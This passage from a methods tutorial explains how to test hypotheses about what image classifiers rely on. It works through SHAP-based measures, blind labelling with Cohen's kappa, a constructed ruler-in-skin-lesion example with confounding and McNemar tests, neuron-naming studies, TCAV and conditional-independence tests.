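Validity depends on a sharp cutoff. If the crossing contributed 79% in every image, the validity would be zero, although the hunch was nearly right. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two measures based on distances between explanations. They choose a reference input that satisfies the hypothesis and calculate how far the explanations of other inputs lie from its explanation. A small median distance means the network behaves similarly across inputs. The other measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random input satisfying the hypothesis lies closer to the reference than a random input that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated.

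In one experiment, Cinà and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture. The correct answer depended only on the sizes of the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape. The network was right 91.5% of the time, but the red shape generally accounted for a small part of the total contribution, and the three shapes together tended to account for less than half. They concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations, although its accuracy could have suggested that it compared the relevant shapes. For a network that recognised vehicles in real photographs, by contrast, the vehicles accounted for much of the contribution, as one would hope.

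Their conclusion about the shapes may be too strong. A network can't identify the largest shape without comparing it with the others, so we should expect the other shapes to contribute somewhat. Writing down rival explanations before the test would have revealed this possibility.

The distance measures also need care. One hypothesis required the red shape to supply at least 10% of the contribution in a correctly classified picture, and another required it to supply less than 5%. Although these hypotheses contradict each other, both had a high AUC and a small median distance, and Cinà and colleagues counted both as good matches. This is probably because the red shape's share of the contribution determines both the distance and whether a picture satisfies the hypothesis, so the two will usually be correlated. To find out which hypothesis describes the network, a user still needs to know how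 many pictures satisfy each one.

Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes SHAP represents the network faithfully, and that results can be sensitive to how the user specifies the hypothesis. They tested it on networks, not on users, so they did not measure how much confirmation bias it prevents. The if–then form is still useful because it makes the user state which inputs the hypothesis covers and what should happen for them. It works equally well when B describes the network's output instead of a heat map.

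### Labelling the feature without seeing the output

To test a written hypothesis about rulers, someone has to decide which photographs contain one. If that person can see the network's output, their decisions in doubtful cases can make rulers seem associated with that output when they aren't. Suppose the network labels 100 photographs malignant and 100 benign, and each group has 20 photographs with a clear ruler and 10 with a doubtful object. A rater who counts the doubtful objects as rulers only in the malignant group will record 30 rulers there and 20 in the benign group. The network would then appear to label 60% of photographs with rulers malignant (30 of 50), compared with 47% of the rest (70 of 150), although rulers were equally common in both groups.

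The remedy is blind labelling, in which raters do not see the network's output. It also helps to hide the hypothesis from them, which the user can do by asking them to record several features, such as rulers, coins, pen marks and hair, without saying which one matters. In the constructed case, raters might still guess the output from the look of the lesion, so the user could cover each lesion with a grey disc.

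Two raters working separately show whether the labelling rule is clear enough. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading, because two people who both say "no ruler" most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of photographs on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

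Suppose two raters label 100 photographs. Both record a ruler in 15, neither does in 75, and each records a ruler in 5 where the other does not, so they agree on 90%. Each used "ruler" for 20% of the photographs, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and κ = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. If instead each rater records only five rulers, and never in the same photograph, they still agree on 90%, but pₑ is 0.905 and κ is about −0.05. The label is then useless, because the raters agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

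A high kappa does not mean the labels are right. If both raters overlook small rulers at the edge of the frame, they will agree on the wrong label for those photographs. The user can catch some of these errors by examining a sample of photographs closely at full size.

Label errors that have nothing to do with the network's output usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs contain some feature, and that a network gives a certain label to 60% of those and 40% of the others, a difference of 20 percentage points. The raters miss 40 of the 200 and wrongly record the feature in 40 of the other 800. Of the 200 photographs recorded as having the feature, 160 really have it, and the network gives its label to 56% of the 200. Among the remaining 800 it gives the label to 41%. The difference has shrunk to 15 points. In general, with errors of this kind,

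observed difference = true difference × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of "feature present" labels that are correct and b is the share of "feature absent" labels that are correct. In this case that is 20 × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 15. Careless labelling therefore reduces the power of the test.

Errors that do depend on the output can push the result either way, as the unblinded rater's did. Blind raters can make them too. If the network labels blurred photographs benign and raters overlook rulers in blurred photographs, they will record rulers more often in the sharper photographs, which the network labels malignant more often. Adding photographs doesn't remove this error, and it makes the false result look more certain.

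### From face pairs to a tested feature

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) took a hypothesis from pictures to independently labelled data while keeping the researchers' own impressions out of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to know which features of defendants' faces affect judges' decisions to jail them before trial. Using records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a network to predict the decision from the pixels of the mug shot alone. Its predictions were far from perfect, with an AUC of 0.625. But known characteristics, including age, gender, race, skin tone and ratings of attractiveness and trustworthiness, explained only about 22% of the variation in those predictions, so the network had evidently picked up something else.

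Ludwig and Mullainathan made artificial pairs of mug shots to show people, because any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. People who compared real pairs correctly guessed which defendant the judge had jailed only 51.4% of the time. To make the artificial pairs, the researchers trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots, started from one of its faces, and gradually changed the face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. In one pair, the predictions were 13% and 41%, compared with an average detention rate of 23.3%. The two faces otherwise looked much alike.

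They checked this procedure on a feature with a known name before using it on an unknown one. When the pairs differed in predicted age, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention. They guessed which face had the higher prediction, earned money for correct guesses, and learned the right answer after each pair. Their accuracy started near 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Finally, they described the difference in their own words.

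Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately did not name the difference themselves. They compare the risk of doing so to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the participants' descriptions into categories. When one assistant put a description into a category, another did the same 60% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Nearly 40% of participants had described how well-groomed the person looked. Participants' answers didn't seem to depend much on which pairs they saw. Among people who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who reported grooming, 31% reported it too, close to the 35% in the whole group for that comparison.

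Agreement among viewers is not evidence about the network, so a separate group of 343 people rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. In 9,604 photographs that the network had not been trained on, an increase of one standard deviation in grooming went with a fall of 1.74 percentage points in the predicted chance of jail. This relationship hardly changed when the analysis controlled for all the known characteristics.

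The ratings were very noisy. The correlation between two people's ratings of the same photograph was only 0.14. Averaging helps, and these 9,604 photographs had 10.8 ratings each on average. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of such an average is about

(10.8 × 0.14) / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64,

assuming that the raters' errors are independent. The observed correlation would then be about 80% (the square root of 0.64) of what perfectly reliable ratings would give. A single rating per photograph would have reduced it to about 37%. Where a feature is a matter of impression, it is therefore worth paying for many raters.

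Grooming explained only a small part of the predictions, so they repeated the procedure. They trained a new predictor on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and made new pairs that differed in other ways. This time about 22% of the comments from 52 people referred to how heavy or full the face looked. Separate raters again labelled the real photographs, and an increase of one standard deviation in this feature went with a 2.17-point fall in the predicted chance of jail.

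Both features also predicted judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the difference was 7 points. By comparison, the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Once the analysis included the network's prediction, grooming added almost nothing, as one would expect if the network had already captured it.

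The study is good evidence that the procedure finds features associated with a network's predictions, but it is weaker evidence that "well-groomed" is the right name for one of them. The most common words in the descriptions included "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy", which would also fit a narrower hypothesis about facial hair, and the ratings of general grooming can't show which hypothesis is right. The two new features and all the known ones together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network had learned remained unnamed.

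The evidence on causes is also incomplete. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked participants to act as judges and showed them artificial faces randomly altered to look more or less groomed or heavy. Participants chose jail more often when the faces looked less groomed or less heavy. This suggests that appearance could affect people's decisions, although the participants were not judges. The experiment doesn't establish that grooming is decisive for the network, because the original pairs could have differed in several properties at once.

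### The ruler hypothesis in writing

In the constructed case, the user works alone and has no budget for hundreds of raters, but can still keep the main safeguards. Before opening the confirmation set, the user writes down six entries:

| Entry | The ruler hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Feature and labelling rule | A ruler is a strip with at least two visible measuring marks. It counts even if part of it is outside the frame. Coins, pen marks and plain stickers do not count. Raters may answer "unclear". |
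| Population of inputs | Photographs of skin lesions from the same clinics as the collection, represented by the 1,000 sealed photographs. |
| Network quantity | The label, malignant or benign. |
| Expected direction and smallest effect that matters | The network labels photographs with a ruler malignant at least 10 percentage points more often than photographs without one. Removing the ruler changes the label from malignant to benign at least 10 points more often than a sham edit, which alters a similar area but leaves the ruler alone. |
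| Rival explanations | Doctors measure lesions that already look worrying. Rulers appear mostly in close-ups. Rulers come mostly from one clinic with its own lighting. The network responds to any object beside the lesion. |
| Result that would refute it | The 95% confidence interval for either difference lies entirely below 10 points. |

The user chose a threshold of 10 points because they believe a smaller effect would not change how a clinic should take its photographs. Choosing the number in advance prevents the user from later treating a difference of 2 points as a success because its p-value is small. If the confidence interval includes values both above and below 10 points, the user should report the result as inconclusive.

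A rival explanation is useful only if it predicts something different. If doctors merely measure the lesions that look worrying, removing the ruler will not change the label. If framing is responsible, the network will label close-ups without a ruler malignant about as often as close-ups with one. It is harder to test whether any object would have the same effect as a ruler, because removing the ruler would change the label in both cases. The user needs photographs of lesions beside coins or stickers, or an edit that replaces the ruler with a blank strip of the same size. The raters should therefore record coins, stickers and close-ups as well as rulers.

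The user also needs to decide in advance how to handle unclear cases. The main analysis will leave them out. The user will then repeat it twice, once counting all of them as rulers and once counting none, and report whether the conclusion changes.

Before using the rule on the sealed photographs in the confirmation set, two raters try it on 100 photographs from the exploration set. If their kappa is low, they discuss the disagreements with the user, who rewrites the rule, and the raters try it again on a new batch. Changing the rule is harmless because nobody has looked at the confirmation set yet.

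The user also records which layer supplied the neighbours, how many photographs they looked at, and which other ideas came up during the search. A later correction for multiple testing depends on the record of other ideas. The user needs the same search record when a language model proposes the hypothesis. Finally, the user dates the document, gives a copy to a colleague, and sends the sealed photographs to the raters without the network's labels.

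## Testing whether the feature and the network's response go together

In the constructed case, the raters record a ruler in 200 of the 1,000 sealed photographs and no ruler in the other 800, with no unclear cases. The user then adds the network's labels, which are "malignant" for 90 of the 200 photographs with a ruler (45%) and 200 of the 800 without one (25%). The choice of association test depends on the kind of response.

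### Comparing two proportions

When the response is a class label, the user can compare two proportions with a z-test. The null hypothesis is that the network labels photographs malignant equally often with and without a ruler. If so, the best estimate of that common rate comes from all the photographs together, 290 of 1,000, or 29%. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

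SE = √(0.29 × 0.71 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.036.

Dividing the observed difference by it gives z = 0.20 / 0.036 ≈ 5.6. The two-sided p-value is below one in ten million.

The effect size is the difference itself, 20 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval uses each group's own rate, because it no longer assumes that the two are equal:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/800) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.075.

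The whole interval, from 12.5 to 27.5 points, is above the 10 points the user had chosen as the smallest effect that matters, so the first prediction in the written hypothesis has come true.

### Comparing activations

A unit's activation is often zero for most photographs and large for a few, so a comparison of averages can depend on those few. The Mann-Whitney U test avoids this by using only the order of the values.

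Suppose a unit seems to respond to bicycles. Its activations are 2.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 5.2 for four photographs with a bicycle, and 0, 0.3, 1.1, 2.5 and 3.0 for five without. The user pairs each photograph in the first group with each in the second and counts how many of the 20 pairs have the higher activation for the bicycle photograph. A tie counts as half. The total, called U, is 18. If activation had nothing to do with bicycles, all 126 ways of picking four of the nine values as the bicycle group would be equally likely. Eight of these give a U at least as extreme in either direction (U ≥ 18 or U ≤ 2), so p = 8/126 ≈ 0.06. For larger samples, software converts U to a z-score.

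The corresponding effect size is U divided by the number of pairs, here 18/20 = 0.9. It estimates the probability that a random photograph with a bicycle activates the unit more than a random one without, so 0.5 means no difference. Nine photographs are too few to estimate it precisely. If the same 0.9 came from 40 photographs with a bicycle and 50 without, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.83 to 0.97 by the Hanley–McNeil formula.

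### Shuffling the labels

Both tests assume that the photographs are independent, which repeated photographs of the same lesion would violate. A permutation test is more flexible because it builds the chance distribution from the data:

1. Compute a statistic, such as the number of ruler photographs that the network labels malignant.
2. Shuffle the ruler labels among the photographs and compute the statistic again.
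3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.

In the constructed case, the shuffled counts would average 58, and about 95% of them would fall between 47 and 69. The real count is 90. If the collection had several photographs per patient, the user could shuffle whole patients instead of single photographs. To get a 95% interval for the difference, the user can redraw the patients at random with replacement many times, recompute the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

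The statistic can also compare whole embeddings. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, measured the distance between the average embeddings of two groups of images, then shuffled the group labels. They computed each embedding only once, so even thousands of shuffles take little computation. They also scored each image by how much removing it lowered the statistic. In one check, they compared 200 squares with a group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. The ellipses mostly had positive scores, as expected, and removing the highest-scoring images raised the p-value. A user could apply the same score to see whether a few odd photographs are responsible for a significant result. But a difference between embeddings is evidence only about what the layer represents.

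Shuffling assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every photograph was equally likely to have the ruler. This assumption fails when doctors choose which lesions to measure.

### How the ruler result arose

The user had listed this problem as a rival explanation before opening the confirmation set: doctors measure lesions that already look worrying. The clinics' records include the true diagnosis of each lesion, so the user splits the photographs by diagnosis and compares the network's labels within each group:

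| Lesion | Labelled malignant, with a ruler | Labelled malignant, without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Truly malignant | 80 of 100 (80%) | 117 of 150 (78%) |
| Truly benign | 10 of 100 (10%) | 83 of 650 (13%) |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

The 20-point gap is absent from both groups because it came from the mixture of lesions. Half of the photographs with a ruler show a malignant lesion, compared with 19% of those without. Overall, the network labels 78.8% of malignant lesions and 12.4% of benign ones malignant. If it applied these two rates regardless of rulers, it would label 45.6% of the ruler photographs and 24.9% of the others malignant, almost exactly what the user observed. This is called confounding. A third property, here whether the lesion is malignant, is associated with both the feature and the response, which makes them associated with each other.

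The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines the groups into one result without mixing them. If rulers made no difference among the 250 malignant lesions, we would expect the 100 with a ruler to receive 100 × 197/250 = 78.8 malignant labels. For the benign lesions the expected number is 100 × 93/750 = 12.4. Together that makes 91.2, compared with the observed 90. Each group also has a variance, which measures how much its count would vary by chance:

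variance = r(n − r)m(n − m) / (n²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of photographs in the group, r the number with a ruler and m the number labelled malignant. The two variances are about 10.1 and 9.4, so

χ² = (90 − 91.2)² / 19.5 ≈ 0.07,

which gives p ≈ 0.79. A permutation test that shuffled ruler labels only within each diagnosis would give a similar result, since its counts would centre on 91 instead of 58.

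A large p-value alone is weak evidence that an association is absent, so the user also needs an interval. Mantel-Haenszel weighting of the two groups' differences gives an adjusted difference of −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 4.8. That rules out an average effect of 10 points. The interval for malignant lesions alone runs from about −8 to 12, which doesn't quite rule out an effect of that size. Looking at the groups separately also helps because a ruler that raised the rate in one group and lowered it in the other could produce a combined result near zero.

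The user can adjust only for recorded variables, and a true diagnosis only partly reflects how worrying a lesion looked to the doctor. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also distort the comparison. For example, if doctors used the network's label to decide which patients needed a biopsy, the network's response would have influenced who was in each group when the user split patients by biopsy.

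The split also doesn't prove that rulers have no effect. If rulers push the network towards "malignant", but doctors use them mostly for small lesions, which the network tends to label benign, the two influences could cancel. Separating them requires removing the ruler while leaving the lesion unchanged.

### Testing names for neurons on new images

Researchers have regularly used the Mann-Whitney test to check names for single neurons. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and studied the 64 neurons of a late layer. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for the one that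 best separated the two sets, which for neuron 1 was "cross walk".

Dalal and colleagues tested each name on images they found by searching Google for it. They first checked 80% of these images, and a name passed if at least 80% of the images checked activated the neuron. Twenty of the 64 neurons had names that passed. For these, they used the remaining images in a Mann-Whitney test of the null hypothesis that a neuron's activations do not differ between images retrieved under its own name and images retrieved under other names. They rejected the null hypothesis for 19 of the 20 neurons.

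The label "crosswalk" fit neuron 1 well. The neuron activated on 43 of the 47 crosswalk images kept for the second test (91%), compared with 29% of the other images, and its median activation was 4.13 for crosswalk images and 0 for the others. The label that failed was "building", for neuron 0, which activated on 81% of building images and 73% of the others.

This design is confirmatory because the test images were not used to come up with the names. But a name can pass without being the right one. Dalal and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, propose names from lists of the objects in the images, and it called neuron 1 "Street Scene". That name passed both checks too, with nearly the same percentages. The comparison images came from searches for things like shower stalls, saucepans and skyscrapers, so a neuron that responds to any street would respond more to crosswalk images than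 to most of the comparison images. Dalal and colleagues also noticed other road elements in the non-crosswalk images that activated neuron 1. To choose between the names, they would have needed pictures of streets with and without crosswalks.

The p-values also say little about how selective a neuron is. Neuron 49, "footboard, chain", had p = 0.005, but its z-score corresponds to an effect size of only about 0.63. "Bedroom", GPT-4's name for the same neuron, separated the images much better. (GPT-4's names passed the second test in 25 of 27 cases, although one reported failure, with z = −2.4 and p = 0.164, looks like a misprint for 0.0164.)

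It is also unclear what counted as activating a neuron. The table captions give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum. An earlier version, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), gives this threshold as 8.72 for neuron 1 and reports that 91% of the crosswalk images reached it. Their average activation would then be at least 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists many of the same percentages under "activation above zero", and the first check probably used that criterion. If so, a name passed when 80% of its images activated the neuron at all.

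The error-margin study measured how often neurons activate for the wrong images. Neuron 43, named "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), activated for 96% of central reservation images and 85% of other images. Requiring several neurons to activate together reduced these errors. Three neurons named for skyscrapers each activated for 52% to 70% of other images, but all three activated together for only 29% of other images and still did so for 95% of skyscraper images.

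Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these rates as the chance that a name is wrong. Neuron 62, "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron exceeds this level, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the chance of error also depends on how common buffets are. If 2% of photographs showed a buffet and the neuron exceeded this level for all of them, about 86% of the images above that level would still have no buffet. On a second set of images, from the collection used to train the network, the rate for images without a buffet was 25.8%, about twice the rate on the Google images. For many other names, the rate was lower on the second set.

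*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the 2024 procedure with another network and another image collection, SUN2012. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed the first check, and 29 of those passed the Mann-Whitney test. The three that failed were named "cars", "plant" and "field". Six of the 32 neurons had the same name, "snowy mountain".

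Their results also show why the second batch of images is necessary. Five of the 32 names fell below the 80% threshold on that batch, scoring between 65% and 75%. All five had barely passed on the first batch, with 80% to 85%, so some had probably passed by luck. Four of the five still had p below 0.05, since a neuron can respond more to its own images than to others without responding reliably to most of its own. Testing dozens of names also calls for a correction for multiple testing.

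### TCAV: testing a direction

Many features don't have a neuron of their own. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests a direction in a layer. A user can apply it to find out, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score.

1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 concept images.
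2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector, v.
3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how the zebra score h would change if the layer's activations f(x) moved a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
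4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
5. Repeat with new sets of random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

For a layer with two numbers, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the zebra score's gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2). Then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. If S is positive for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.7.

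The last step includes repetition because any set of images produces a direction, even a meaningless one. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed it.

Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV scores with a separate estimate of what networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the captions were wrong, and trained a network on each version. They then estimated how much each network relied on the picture by measuring its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, the networks' reliance on the picture varied, and the scores followed it closely.

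The 500 results come from 500 sets of random images, so a significant t-test shows that the score doesn't depend on the choice of random images. The concept images and the zebra photographs stay the same in every run, so the test doesn't show that another person's pictures of stripes would give the same answer. With 500 runs, even a small departure from 0.5 can also be significant. For example, an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives t ≈ 4.5.

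A score of 0.5 can also be a poor baseline. Most networks compute a class score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph. Every direction then scores exactly 0 or 1, even a meaningless one. A better check is to replace the concept images with random images, repeat the whole procedure many times, and see whether the real concept's score stands out from the random ones. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of this check that averages the derivatives instead of counting the positive ones.

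The direction is also uncertain. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that it depends on the random images and the randomness in training the classifier. Using more images makes the direction more stable, but according to *α-TCAV* (2026), the score doesn't necessarily stabilize at the same rate. One likely reason is that the score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a slight change in direction can flip the sign for many photographs whose derivatives are close to zero.

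Confounding remains possible, because the direction represents whatever distinguishes the concept images from the random ones. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures. A "ruler" direction learned from clinical photographs could likewise partly represent close-up skin. Unlike a comparison of existing examples, TCAV changes the activations, but only by a tiny step that may not match any real photograph. A high score is evidence that the network is sensitive to the direction, but it doesn't show that adding or removing a ruler would change the label.

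### Conditional independence

Splitting the photographs by diagnosis was a simple case of a stricter question: does the ruler tell us anything about the network's label that we don't already know from the lesion's condition? If not, the label and the ruler are conditionally independent given the condition. In symbols, for a response Y, a feature Z and other features C,

P(Y | Z, C) = P(Y | C).

Splitting soon becomes impractical as C grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of sealed photographs.

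Teneggi and Sulam (2024) developed tests for this situation in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. They worked mainly with models trained on both images and text, and measured how much of a concept an image contained by comparing the image's embedding with the embedding of the concept's name. In one of their illustrations, "stick" may go with the prediction "dog" because dogs often appear with sticks, but it may add no information about the prediction once we know how much "tail" and "paws" the image contains.

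To test whether "stick" adds information about the model's output beyond the other concepts, the researchers replace the amount of "stick" in each of many images with a random value that is plausible given the image's other concepts. If "stick" adds nothing, the real values will be no more strongly associated with the model's output than the substitutes are.

They run the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with wealth of 1 and stakes part of it in each round on being able to tell the real value from the substitute, using patterns learned in earlier rounds. After round t the wealth is

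Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ),

where vₜ is the share staked and κₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the bettor can't expect to gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose each win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. A bettor who wins half the rounds gains nothing on average. One who wins 70% typically reaches 20 after about 50 rounds, and one who wins 90% after about 21. The user can check the wealth after every image and stop at any time without raising the error rate above 5%. With an ordinary p-value, repeated checking would produce extra false positives.

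Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. A strong effect of a rare feature could take many images to detect, so this ranking reflects how common a feature is as well as how important it is.

The tests were tried on eight models with photographs of animals. For each of ten species, the tests ranked the ten attributes most often present and ten absent ones, and were scored by how many of the top ten were present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the conditional test scored 0.57, and a simpler test that ignores the other concepts scored 0.65. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so neither result is impressive. Counting only present attributes as correct is also debatable, since a model could reasonably use the absence of stripes to rule out a zebra.

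The 5% guarantee requires the substitutes to come from the correct distribution, which Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate for real photographs. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) notes that no test of conditional independence can control false positives without additional assumptions, and that existing betting tests are fragile when they rely on an estimate of this distribution. The paper's modified test greatly reduces the excess false positives but still needs assumptions.

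Even a perfect test of conditional independence would not identify decisive features. In another experiment, Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images, which they generated so that the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. In images with orange threes, their test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes. They criticize Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, for highlighting only the red threes. But a network can count red threes correctly without using the fives, and this one counted them correctly over 99% of the time. The fives help an observer predict the network's answer because of how the images were made, and painting over them might leave the answer unchanged.

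## Testing whether changing the feature changes the output

Even after the sealed photographs were split by diagnosis, another difference between them, such as lesion size, could have hidden an effect of rulers on the network. An intervention test avoids this problem by comparing a photograph with an edited copy of itself, so the lesion, the patient and the clinic are the same in both.

Neural networks suit this kind of test unusually well. A network can process both versions of a photograph, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Most image classifiers also give the same output every time for the same input, so any difference in output comes from the edit. The edit may still have changed more than the ruler.

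### Four ways to edit an input

The simplest edit is a mask, such as a grey rectangle over the ruler, which leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. But the rectangle also hides some skin, adds four sharp edges, and still shows the ruler's position and length. The network has probably never seen a grey rectangle on skin, so its response may have little to do with rulers. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, make the same objection to tests that blur part of an image or add noise to it.

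Another option is to insert the feature into photographs that lack it. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, did this for a network that classifies skin lesions. They grouped photographs by appearance and by heat maps of what influenced the network, looked through the groups, and found one of pictures with black frames. When they added black frames to the photographs, the network's prediction switched from benign to malignant for 22% of them. Insertion leaves most of the picture unchanged, but a frame also covers the corners, so a frame of the same size in another colour would be a useful comparison. They judged hypotheses by the average change in the prediction, which can miss a feature that raises the prediction in some pictures and lowers it in others.

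A result for one network may not hold for another. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), inserted frames lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 12.7% for the least affected of three networks and 56.6% for the most affected. Inserted rulers lowered the score less. In *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), rulers in the test photographs lowered the performance of every melanoma model.

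The user can also replace the feature with something plausible, such as by using an inpainting program to fill the ruler's area with skin that matches its surroundings. The rest of the picture stays the same, but the fill may look smeared or cover part of the lesion. If one end of the ruler remains visible, the program may draw the ruler back in. The result can also depend on the program and the size of the area. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that filling in the dark corners of lesion photographs improved most measures of performance only marginally, but that one of the two programs raised accuracy by 11% for the largest dark corners.

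Some properties, such as age or lighting, have no outline to fill in. A generative model can change them by redrawing the whole picture, but this doesn't guarantee that anything else stays the same. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one such edit to a face changed hair colour, gender and makeup at once. Small edits barely altered the image, and large ones made it unrealistic. *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in experiments on chest X-rays. The method that shifted the intended finding more also altered more of the image and shifted other findings slightly more.

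In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. That makes it less likely that the classifier was reacting to obvious flaws, but a realistic image could still differ from the original in several ways instead of only the intended one.

### The ruler, the tint and the sham edit

A good design uses three versions of each photograph: the original, a copy without the feature, and a copy with a sham edit. For the ruler, the sham edit could use the same inpainting program to refill a strip of bare skin, as long and wide as the ruler and equally far from the lesion. If the network reacts to the program's texture, its output will change for both edited copies.

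In the constructed case, the user removes the ruler from the 200 sealed photographs that contain one:

| Label before removal | Malignant after | Benign after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 84 | 6 |
| Benign | 5 | 105 |

McNemar's test uses only the 11 photographs whose label changed. If removing the ruler has no consistent effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. The probability that at least 6 of the 11 changes are away from malignant is then exactly 0.5, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 1. The share labelled malignant fell by half a percentage point, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.7.

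The user had predicted in writing that removing the rulers would change labels from malignant to benign at least 10 percentage points more often than a sham edit would. Removal changed the label this way in 6 of 200 photographs, or 3%, and the upper end of the interval is only about 6%. A sham edit can't change fewer than zero labels, so the prediction has failed even before the user runs one. For a null result, it is more important to have blind raters confirm that the rulers are gone.

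The user should report the total number of flips as well as the p-value. If removal had flipped the labels of 40 photographs in each direction, McNemar's test would also have given p = 1, even though the edit would clearly have affected the network. It also makes sense to compare the scores, because smaller changes, such as a fall in the malignant score from 0.95 to 0.70, do not show up in the labels.

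While browsing, the user had noted another suspect, a blue-white tint in some photographs. Neutralising it in 200 photographs changes 38 labels from malignant to benign and 12 from benign to malignant. With this many changes, the usual approximation to McNemar's test works well:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (38 − 12)² / (38 + 12) ≈ 13.5,

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. This gives p ≈ 0.0002. The share labelled malignant fell by 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 20.

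This result does not yet show that the network responds to the tint itself, because the edit recoloured the whole picture. A suitable sham edit would shift the colours of the same photographs by the same amount in another direction, perhaps towards green. If that changed 30 labels to benign and 6 to malignant, the net change of 24 would be nearly as large as the 26 from neutralising the tint, and the network would probably be reacting to any recolouring. If the sham edit changed only a few labels, about equally in both directions, the case for the tint would be much stronger.

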